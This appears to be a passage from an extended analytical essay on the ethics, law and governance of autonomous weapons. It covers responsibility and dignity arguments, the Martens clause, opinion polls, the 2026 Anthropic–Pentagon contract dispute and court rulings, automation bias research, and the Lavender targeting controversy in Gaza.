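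David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes a similar case from experience in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He believes that experienced operators who know the law could use these weapons to reduce misidentification and civilian deaths. An uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer than a crewed one, and hunger and lack of sleep don't impair its software.

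Deptula's best example supports a narrower claim. He commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the Iraqi military had placed air-defense weapons beside legally protected sites. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which could destroy the weapons without an explosion. This closely resembles the case of the radar beside the clinic. Deptula's admirable solution worked because humans knew what stood next to each target and chose a suitable bomb. The twelve munitions don't have this information and can't change warheads in flight.

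Precision and autonomy are also separate properties. Heather Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that even an unguided bomb could be autonomous. Deptula argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets. This confuses autonomy with precision, since a weapon can select its targets badly.

None of this refutes the prediction that autonomous weapons could sometimes do better than soldiers. Sparrow himself expects them to be reliable in restricted settings and lists attacks on enemy air defenses among the easier cases.

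### If fewer people die with less deliberation

Heyns maintains that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, it wouldn't matter whether autonomous weapons caused fewer wrongful deaths. This is hard to accept in extreme cases. If human troops would kill ten civilians in a village and the weapons would kill two, rejecting the weapons means eight more civilians die. And because the weapons are mostly aimed at enemy fighters, a ban may protect the fighters' dignity while civilians die as a result.

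Sparrow objects to judging autonomous weapons against the average soldier. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, the fact that other soldiers kill three does not excuse him. That is right about the soldier, but a commander who picks the method with the lowest expected number of wrongful deaths isn't negligent. If it is wrong to send machines that will predictably make mistakes, it should also be wrong to send soldiers who will predictably make more.

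Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons by considering how risk is distributed, rather than by adding up deaths. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11 but make the risk five times higher for a million people, which seems unfair to them. Another would reduce the expected deaths to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, so nobody would be worse off. Autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy if they kept one side's soldiers out of danger and also exposed the other side's civilians to less risk. Simpson and Müller conclude that the weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as is technically feasible.

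These are good conditions, but they depend on what the weapons are compared with. Sparrow notes that civilians who prefer robots to soldiers are choosing between two threats they never agreed to. Robots may also make leaders more willing to use force, because their own troops are safer. If each attack caused 40% fewer wrongful deaths but there were twice as many attacks, the total would rise by 20%. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous weapons can erode moral restraint in the people who use them, as killing becomes an authorized routine. An army would therefore have to count deaths over a whole campaign as well as errors per strike.

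Asaro proposes that if software recognizes civilians better than people do, it could advise a person, who then decides. This is the best arrangement when there is time and a working radio link. Sometimes there is neither, and a commander has to choose between an autonomous weapon and a cruder one. Roff, like Filler, thinks it is wrong to insist on the cruder weapon merely because it is more familiar or because a human fires it.

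For weapons aimed at objects, careful deliberation before launch seems to be enough if there is good evidence that an autonomous weapon will wrongly kill fewer people where a commander wants to use it. Deptula's argument also depends on that deliberation, because the experienced operators he relies on have to decide whether, where and when to use the weapon.

### The radar munitions under both arguments

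A commander can be held responsible for what the twelve munitions do over an empty desert. The munitions match signals by a fixed rule, so Sparrow's comparison with artillery applies, and the commander can know the error rate and refuse to launch. If a munition then hits a decoy truck and kills its driver, the commander must explain the decision to launch but may not deserve blame.

The argument from dignity draws attention to the radars' crews, whom an officer could easily forget. If each crew has five people (an invented figure), twelve successful strikes could kill sixty soldiers. A commander who asks whether the mission justifies killing up to sixty people, rather than thinking only about "destroying radars", has considered those deaths, even without knowing the soldiers' names or which radars they operate. The launch is then acceptable on Heyns's version of the argument, and probably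 on the ICRC's if the area and time are limited tightly enough. It is still not acceptable on Asaro's, because nobody makes a specific decision about each crew.

The two arguments give different results when the launch is over a town. If a munition strikes beside the clinic, there is no responsibility gap, because the commander knew that this could happen, chose to launch and is responsible for the deaths. But having someone to blame doesn't protect the patients. The argument from dignity comes closer to protecting them, because the commander can't have properly considered deaths in a place that nobody has checked. Humanitarian law protects them more directly, by requiring the commander to take precautions.

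### The same munitions set to hunt people

Now suppose engineers replace the radio sensor with a camera and software that looks for armed men. The commander launches the twelve munitions into the same square for the same two hours.

Their behavior becomes much harder to foresee. Sparrow points out that the software would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honor. A gravely wounded soldier, whom the law protects, can look much like one lying in ambush. Asaro describes the guidelines for deciding when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting. Their actions must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other, and a camera can't detect most of this.

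Even very accurate software would flag some civilians as fighters, and these errors matter because civilians usually far outnumber fighters. In an invented example, a town of 20,000 people includes 100 enemy fighters, and the software flags 95% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians. It would flag 95 fighters and about 20 civilians, so roughly one in six flagged people would be a civilian. If the twelve munitions attacked flagged people at random, the chance of hitting at least one civilian would be about 90%. The problem is smaller for radars because few civilian objects transmit a similar signal.

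A commander who knew these figures and launched anyway would be responsible for the civilian deaths, and probably guilty of a crime. The responsibility argument therefore rules out the launch over the town, but not every use of such a weapon. A named commander with good test results could meet the argument's requirements for authorizing it in a remote area that contained only enemy soldiers. Simpson and Müller would also allow a launch there if it put civilians at less risk than human troops would.

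The argument from dignity is strongest here. Human Rights Watch objects that such weapons reduce people to data points. This is accurate, because whether a particular person may be killed depends on software matching an image to a pattern. With the radars, the commander could at least judge the role of a whole crew in advance. A commander cannot do that with armed men, because one may be attacking, another guarding his goats, and a third about to surrender.

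The possibility of surrender is a better reason for refusing to authorize the launch than any convention about respect. A soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands, and a human enemy can see this and hold fire. If the munition's software can't reliably recognize surrender, the soldier has no way to stop the attack. The commander can't correct for this at launch, because nobody knows yet who will try to surrender. Simpson and Müller's conditions don't address this problem either, since they concern the risk to civilians.

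These reasons support the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, at least until such weapons can reliably recognize surrender and injury. The ban would still let a commander use the munitions against a particular group of soldiers that scouts were watching, as long as a person selected the group and could call off the attack if the soldiers put up their hands.

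## Whose moral and social norms count

Coffey wanted moral and social rules to define the proper use of autonomous weapons, but he didn't specify whose rules. There is some case for taking them from the public, the military profession, established practice among armed forces or the companies that supply the technology. These sources conflict, and none has undisputed authority over the others.

### Public conscience in the law of war

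International law already appeals to public morality through the Martens clause. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 2025; first published in 1997) traces it to an 1899 conference in The Hague, where governments couldn't agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states wanted to recognize them as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, von Martens, got past the disagreement with a declaration about cases the written rules didn't cover. Under the 1977 version, civilians and combatants in such cases remain protected by principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

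Lawyers still disagree about what the clause can do. Sparrow, in a post for the ICRC (2017), describes a narrow reading, on which it merely reminds states that customary law binds them, and a broad reading, on which public conscience alone can make a weapon unlawful. On a moderate reading between these, the clause can't ban anything, but it can guide the interpretation of existing treaties.

The International Court of Justice could have settled the legal force of the Martens Clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant. The United Kingdom accepted that a weapon isn't lawful just because no treaty bans it, but argued that a ban would still need a rule of customary law. The court said little more than that the clause had been "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Judge Shahabuddeen objected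 in a dissent that a clause that only reminds states of norms found elsewhere does not lay down a norm.

This is a good objection to the narrow reading, but it doesn't establish the broad one, because the clause also has some legal effect under the moderate reading. Human Rights Watch needed the broad reading in 2018, when it argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause and that states should ban them. The legal scholar Christopher Greenwood considers public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law. The moderate reading avoids that problem. It wouldn't outlaw the twelve radar-hunting munitions, but it could support a demanding interpretation of the precautions a commander must take before launching them near a town.

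Ticehurst prefers a broader role for the clause because military powers can block treaties and prevent new customary rules from forming. The Geneva conference of November 2026 illustrates the problem. Shahabuddeen looked for evidence of the public conscience in UN General Assembly resolutions, and by that method the 163 votes for October's resolution on autonomous weapons count as evidence. But those governments voted for international controls in general and didn't say how much a commander must know before a launch.

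### What the surveys measure

Campaigners often use opinion polls to gauge the public conscience. The most relevant recent one is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 US adults for the group from 6 to 8 March, with a margin of error of two percentage points. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the NSCAI.

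| Who commissioned or ran it | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should decisions about lethal force "involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI? | 75% agreed, 11% disagreed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life, without a human making the final decision? | 29% agreed, 57% disagreed |
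| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life? | 72% in favor, 13% against |
| ITIF | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% said yes |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Should the military develop AI-enabled weapons? | 39% in favor, 48% against |

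The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Few people would want killing "left entirely to artificial intelligence systems", so the wording makes it easy to agree. The wording is also compatible with the radar launch, if careful thought beforehand counts as human judgment.

The same poll suggests that some people see it this way. About 1,661 respondents wanted meaningful human judgment, and 632 would sometimes let a weapon decide on its own. Those numbers add up to 2,293, so at least 93 of the 2,200 people, about 4%, agreed with both. The poll doesn't show whether they were careless or meant that a human should think hard before launch and let the machine choose the target afterwards.

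Opinions also depend on the scenario. Gallup found that support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other nations develop them first. Brookings found a similar pattern in an August 2018 online survey of 2,000 adult internet users. Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) used survey experiments and found that Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US troops.

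People's views can shift in this way without their being confused. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties in a University of Maryland survey would support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Someone can consistently want nobody to have these weapons and still not want their country to be the only one without them.

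Sparrow has more basic doubts about polls. The clause presumably refers to the conscience of the whole world, which nobody can reliably survey, and most people know little about these weapons. He proposes that the public conscience is what emerges from open and inclusive debate, in which people have to give reasons that can persuade others. This is a better standard than a poll, but it doesn't specify who decides when the debate has reached a conclusion. Within one country, the best available answer is an elected legislature, so Congress's work on the defense bill deserves to be taken more seriously than any poll result. The world has no equivalent, and the delegations that rewrote the UN experts' text in September met behind closed doors, which doesn't meet Sparrow's standard of open debate.

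### The military profession

Soldiers have moral codes of their own. The US Army's values, for example, include duty, honor, integrity and personal courage. Soldiers have a strong claim to be heard because they carry out the attacks and have to live with them afterwards. But their values are too general to settle much about a new weapon. Two officers of complete integrity could disagree about whether a 2% error rate is acceptable near a town.

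The duty to refuse unlawful orders is more definite. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers accused of war crimes generally haven't been able to use a plainly criminal order as a defense. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows soldiers to infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. It doesn't accept conscience or personal philosophy as an excuse for disobeying a lawful order. So a subordinate who thinks a launch is lawful but wrong can object but can't refuse. A commander with discretion over the launch can decide against it for moral reasons.

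Autonomous weapons make the duty to refuse less effective. The crew that launches the twelve munitions receives coordinates, a target profile and a time limit, none of which looks criminal. Only the commander's staff might know about the clinic. If an artillery crew shelled the same square for two hours, someone might learn about the clinic halfway through and stop firing. The crew that launches the munitions can refuse only before launch, when it has less reason to do so.

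Members of the profession also disagree with one another. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic against the Pentagon's current leaders. Even if officers agreed, civilian control would still limit their authority. They can reasonably adopt stricter rules for themselves than the government requires, but not looser ones.

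### A norm that nobody chose

Armed forces may also have set a standard by using these weapons. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that decades of routine use have created a social norm, an unwritten understanding of what is appropriate, about how much human control is enough. Bode thinks this norm requires too little control.

Much of the evidence comes from air defense systems, which 89 states operate. From the 1960s, designers automated these systems because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. In the French Crotale, software detects and tracks targets, and an operator has a limited time to override it. Operators of such systems often have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have a few seconds to decide about a machine they don't fully understand. Each step toward automation had a military reason, but Bode argues that together these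 steps made a reduced human role look normal.

Loitering munitions follow the same pattern. At least 15 militaries have them, and the anti-personnel models in Bode's research can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. Many seem to have a latent ability to attack without human approval. Bode describes the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that its manufacturer, STM, had advertised as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the drone to attack militias autonomously. STM then said that the drone's missions are fully performed by an operator.

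Bode concludes that policymakers should choose the standard openly instead of inheriting it, and start by specifying each person's role in the process. A person whose job is to prevent accidents needs different information from one whose job is to be accountable.

The history is persuasive, but the evidence of harm is less complete. Bode's analysis of air defense drew on the destruction of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire in 2003. People decided to fire in the airliner cases, which shows that a human decision can be a poor safeguard, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how often such systems worked correctly. A small human role may also be right for a ship that has seconds to stop a missile. The argument is more convincing about armed forces later applying a standard suited to emergencies at sea to weapons that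 search for targets on land.

State practice has some authority in law, since customary law develops from what states do when they regard it as legally required or permitted. But Ticehurst shows how much this favors states that already own a weapon. In the nuclear case, the United States argued that custom couldn't form over the objection of the states whose interests it affects most.

A practice isn't morally justified just because it is common. For generations, surgeons all operated with unwashed hands without checking the results. Practice can be evidence if someone keeps good records. A navy can learn something about automatic guns at sea from decades of experience with the Phalanx, but very little about munitions used over a town. Even the basic facts can be disputed, as with the Kargu-2.

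### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the norms of one supplier, Anthropic, came into open conflict with the Pentagon's. US defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

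Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons. The company didn't think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. The company also held that dropping the limits would contradict its values and its founders' purpose in creating it. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

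The Pentagon's main reason was that authority over military operations should belong to the president and the commanders. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over those operations. Officials also worried about relying on software whose maker might object in the middle of a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may keep control over lawful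 military uses of technology that missions depend on.

The Pentagon is right that a company has no authority to permit an attack. A commander who had to get a supplier's approval during an operation would be sharing the authorization with someone outside the chain of command. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A contract restriction agreed in advance limits which tools a commander may use for an attack, but doesn't authorize or forbid the attack itself.

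Anthropic's reliability concerns and its moral objections therefore deserve different treatment. A supplier knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't, so a warning about reliability bears directly on whether a weapon is "properly designed and tested". If a supplier has only moral objections, it can refuse to sell, like anyone else, but it has no special right to govern an army by its values.

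"Any lawful use" prevents suppliers from insisting on any limit beyond the law, even though a lawful attack can still be wrong. The Pentagon can still impose stricter rules on itself, but it can also relax them, and the Arms Control Association read Hegseth's order as a sign that the department would reassess its existing restraints.

The public leans toward the suppliers, though not firmly. In the March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards with a company that refuses such uses. Another 16% would ban the company from doing business in the United States, 12% would force it to allow them, and 31% weren't sure. ITIF found that 65% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products. When asked specifically about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons,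 43% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats said they would let companies restrict those uses. ITIF described Democratic support as largely steady, although it was 15 points lower on the second question.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI did raise them, but accepted different wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

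That condition may exclude very little, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop. If senior reviewers approve a fully autonomous weapon, it's hard to identify a policy that would still require human control over each attack.

As further safeguards, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Running the model only in the cloud seems to keep it out of the twelve munitions, which have no radio link, but wouldn't by itself stop a planner from asking the model which square to search. That choice determines whom the munitions endanger.

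The company also says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood in early 2026, so later changes can't weaken it. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this claim appears to be wrong. The question became more important with the June order to update the directive that the contract cites.

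OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told it that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk.

### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled mostly for the company. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it such a risk. But she held that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

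On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the motive doesn't matter. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

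Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

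The judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, but the September ruling still affects whose norms count. If it stands, a company that tells the Pentagon its product isn't reliable enough for some lethal use, and insists on a contract that excludes that use, may lose much more than the contract. Other companies may then withhold such warnings, which commanders need to authorize a weapon's use responsibly.

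### When the norms conflict

None of these groups represents the people who live in the search area. The poll respondents were Americans, and the officers and suppliers work for one side. Humanitarian law protects those civilians whatever anyone's norms are, so it has to be the minimum standard.

Above that minimum, it makes sense to let each source decide what it is best placed to decide. Elected legislators should decide which kinds of autonomous weapon to allow and how much risk to civilians to tolerate, because the public can hold them to account for those choices. Officers can add stricter limits for a particular mission. Past practice should count only as evidence of how weapons perform. A supplier's warning about reliability should stand until independent tests show that it is wrong. This division is a proposal, and no country has adopted it in this form.

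Suppose the manufacturer of the radar munitions has tested them only over deserts and warns against using them near civilian transmitters. That warning should prevail even if military lawyers approve a launch over a town, other armies fly similar weapons over towns, and the commander has given the attack the careful thought that most of the public would want. Nobody has better data than the manufacturer, so the commander doesn't know the error rate and can't validly authorize the launch. If the tests over towns had gone well and the manufacturer objected only because it disapproved of the war, its objection would give the commander no reason to think the weapon unsafe. The company could stop selling munitions, but it shouldn't be able to disable those already in service.

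Some conflicts will remain even if everyone stays within their role. An officer might refuse to launch over a village even though the legislature allows it and the tests went well. The stricter view is a sensible default, since a mistaken launch is usually harder to correct than a mistaken delay. It shouldn't be absolute, because the alternative to a launch may kill more civilians. Whoever wants to override it should have to show that the alternative would do so.

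### Allies under one order

Allies can share an authorization if their norms differ only in degree. One country might allow launches of up to two hours but never near towns, while its partner allows them near towns but for no more than half an hour. A joint order limited to half an hour and to areas away from towns satisfies both. A single commander should still sign it, so it's clear who is responsible. Each government would have agreed beforehand to let that commander use its forces within those limits.

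This doesn't work if the norms differ in kind. If one ally requires a human to approve every target, no time limit or boundary will make the twelve munitions acceptable to it. That ally would have to stay out of the launch, which is hard if its intelligence staff identified the square or the launchers stand on its territory.

States dealt with this problem in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans those weapons for its members but lets them take part in operations with countries that still use them. In such operations, a member still may not use cluster munitions itself, and may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Allies could adopt a similar rule for autonomous weapons. A country that rejects the radar munitions could then fight alongside one that uses them, but its officers couldn't order a launch, and couldn't ask for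 one when the choice of weapon was theirs alone.

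## When human approval becomes a formality

A country that requires a human to approve every target may get less protection from that rule than it expects. An officer can look at coordinates, press a button and sign the log, and the log looks the same whether the officer thought about the attack for an hour or not at all. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

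The judgment behind an approval can disappear for four reasons:

- Too little time. The threat sets a deadline, as when a missile is seconds away. Extra staff can't move the deadline.
- Too many targets. No single decision is urgent, but the queue is longer than the reviewers can handle. Extra staff do help here, and so does a shorter list.
- Too little information. The reviewer has time but sees only the record the software used. Looking at it for longer won't reveal that it is out of date.
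- Too much trust in the machine. The reviewer could find the mistake but doesn't look for it.

They often occur together, and people tend to blame speed for all of them.

### How many reviewers a target list needs

One reviewer can review 180 targets an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. If software nominates 60 targets an hour and each deserves ten minutes, ten people have to review without a break. Four people could give each target only four minutes, or take the full ten and fall behind by 36 targets an hour.

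The same calculation works for real campaigns. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a fiercely critical commentary, cites the Israeli army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the Gaza war. For the US-Israeli war against Iran, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. In Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*.

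| Campaign | Targets per hour, on average | Reviewers on duty at 10 minutes each | Reviewers on duty at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 35 days | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | 42 | 7 | 42 |
| Iran, first month | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Ukraine, Avengers at its maximum | 71 | 12 | 71 |

These figures are minimums because reviewers work in shifts, nominations arrive in bursts, and the counts for Gaza and Iran leave out any targets that reviewers rejected. Even so, a large army could find a few dozen trained people, or a couple of hundred. If reviews in a long campaign take seconds, somebody has probably chosen to assign too few reviewers.

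Armies may be tempted to assign too few people to review targets, because saving staff is part of the targeting software's appeal. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and identifies possible targets, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had used more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Reviewing sixty nominations an hour, at ten minutes each, would occupy ten of those twenty people full-time.

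### Experiments on automation bias

It is hard to measure automation bias in war, because reviewers rarely record what they would have thought without the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured something close to it in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (This is the same Michael Horowitz whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 directive.)

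Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

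Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while more knowledge teaches them the technology's limits. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

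Switching isn't always a mistake, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to listen to somebody else.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were about the same age and had also attended university. To isolate automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These rates include the many trials in which the advice was right, which lowers them. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

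The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to civilians. This is encouraging, because an authorizer needs to respond to evidence about the adviser.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. That figure looks inflated. It includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. Some of those trials therefore seem to be rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. Still, distrust can kill. According to the researchers, the computer on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overruled it and shot the airliner down.

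The cadets' 8% is not a reliable estimate for a real target list, because they were students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and no one's life depended on their answers. A bigger problem is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone reviewing a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an opinion of their own. Accuracy can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a system could therefore weaken the human check on the mistakes it still makes.

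### Which cases involve autonomous weapons

Most of the well-known cases of hollow approval involve software that advises people, and no autonomous weapon at all.

| Case | What the machine did | What people decided | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, Iraq, 2003 | Tracked and classified aircraft | Whether to launch | Nearly |
| Lavender, Gaza | Flagged people as suspected militants | Whether to treat them as targets and strike | No, advice only |
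| Avengers, Ukraine | Flagged enemy equipment | Whether to attack it | No, advice only |
| Drones with terminal guidance, Ukraine | Steered the last part of the flight | Which target to hit | No, semi-autonomous |
| Octopus interceptor, Ukraine | Found and destroyed incoming drones | The rules for doing so, beforehand | Yes, operator-supervised |
| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Recommended sites to attack | Whether to strike | No, advice only |

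### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. Human errors and an established practice of leaving the automated settings on by default also contributed.

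The Patriot crews had very little time, and the system they were supposed to check gave them wrong information. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because there was no long queue of targets. A crew that waits for certainty when its display indicates an incoming missile may get the people it is defending killed. There was a better chance to prevent the accidents earlier, when commanders made most of the decision by choosing the default settings and how far to rely on the identification system with friendly aircraft nearby.

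### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known account of hollow approval is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, Lavender, that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army relied on it almost completely and didn't require officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. By this account, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) also reported the story, but warned that it couldn't verify the officers' claims.

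If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches only the women among them. It can't show that a man has no connection to Hamas, however long the officer spends on it, so officers needed more information as well as more time.

The army could have found the time to review each name more carefully. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, and spending ten minutes on each takes about 6,170. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in a month. But there was pressure to go faster. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the prime minister asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

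The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is completely false that AI selects targets or that the army uses these tools to strike unlawfully. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its rules require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to decide on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm for that strike alone. The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary that includes testimony from Israeli military personnel. Overton (2026) examines the film in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza*. The military again replied that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives,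 not AI*.

Both accounts could be partly true. The military mostly describes what its procedures require, and the officers described what they saw people do. The 20-second review may also have been only one stage of the process. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) discusses a claim by two Israeli academics that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyzed the recommendations afterwards. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report, think the stories of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would settle much of the disagreement.

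An explanation based on confidence levels shifts responsibility to whoever accepted the error rate, without reducing it. Accepting a 10% error rate for a list of 37,000 people has far larger consequences than any single approval.

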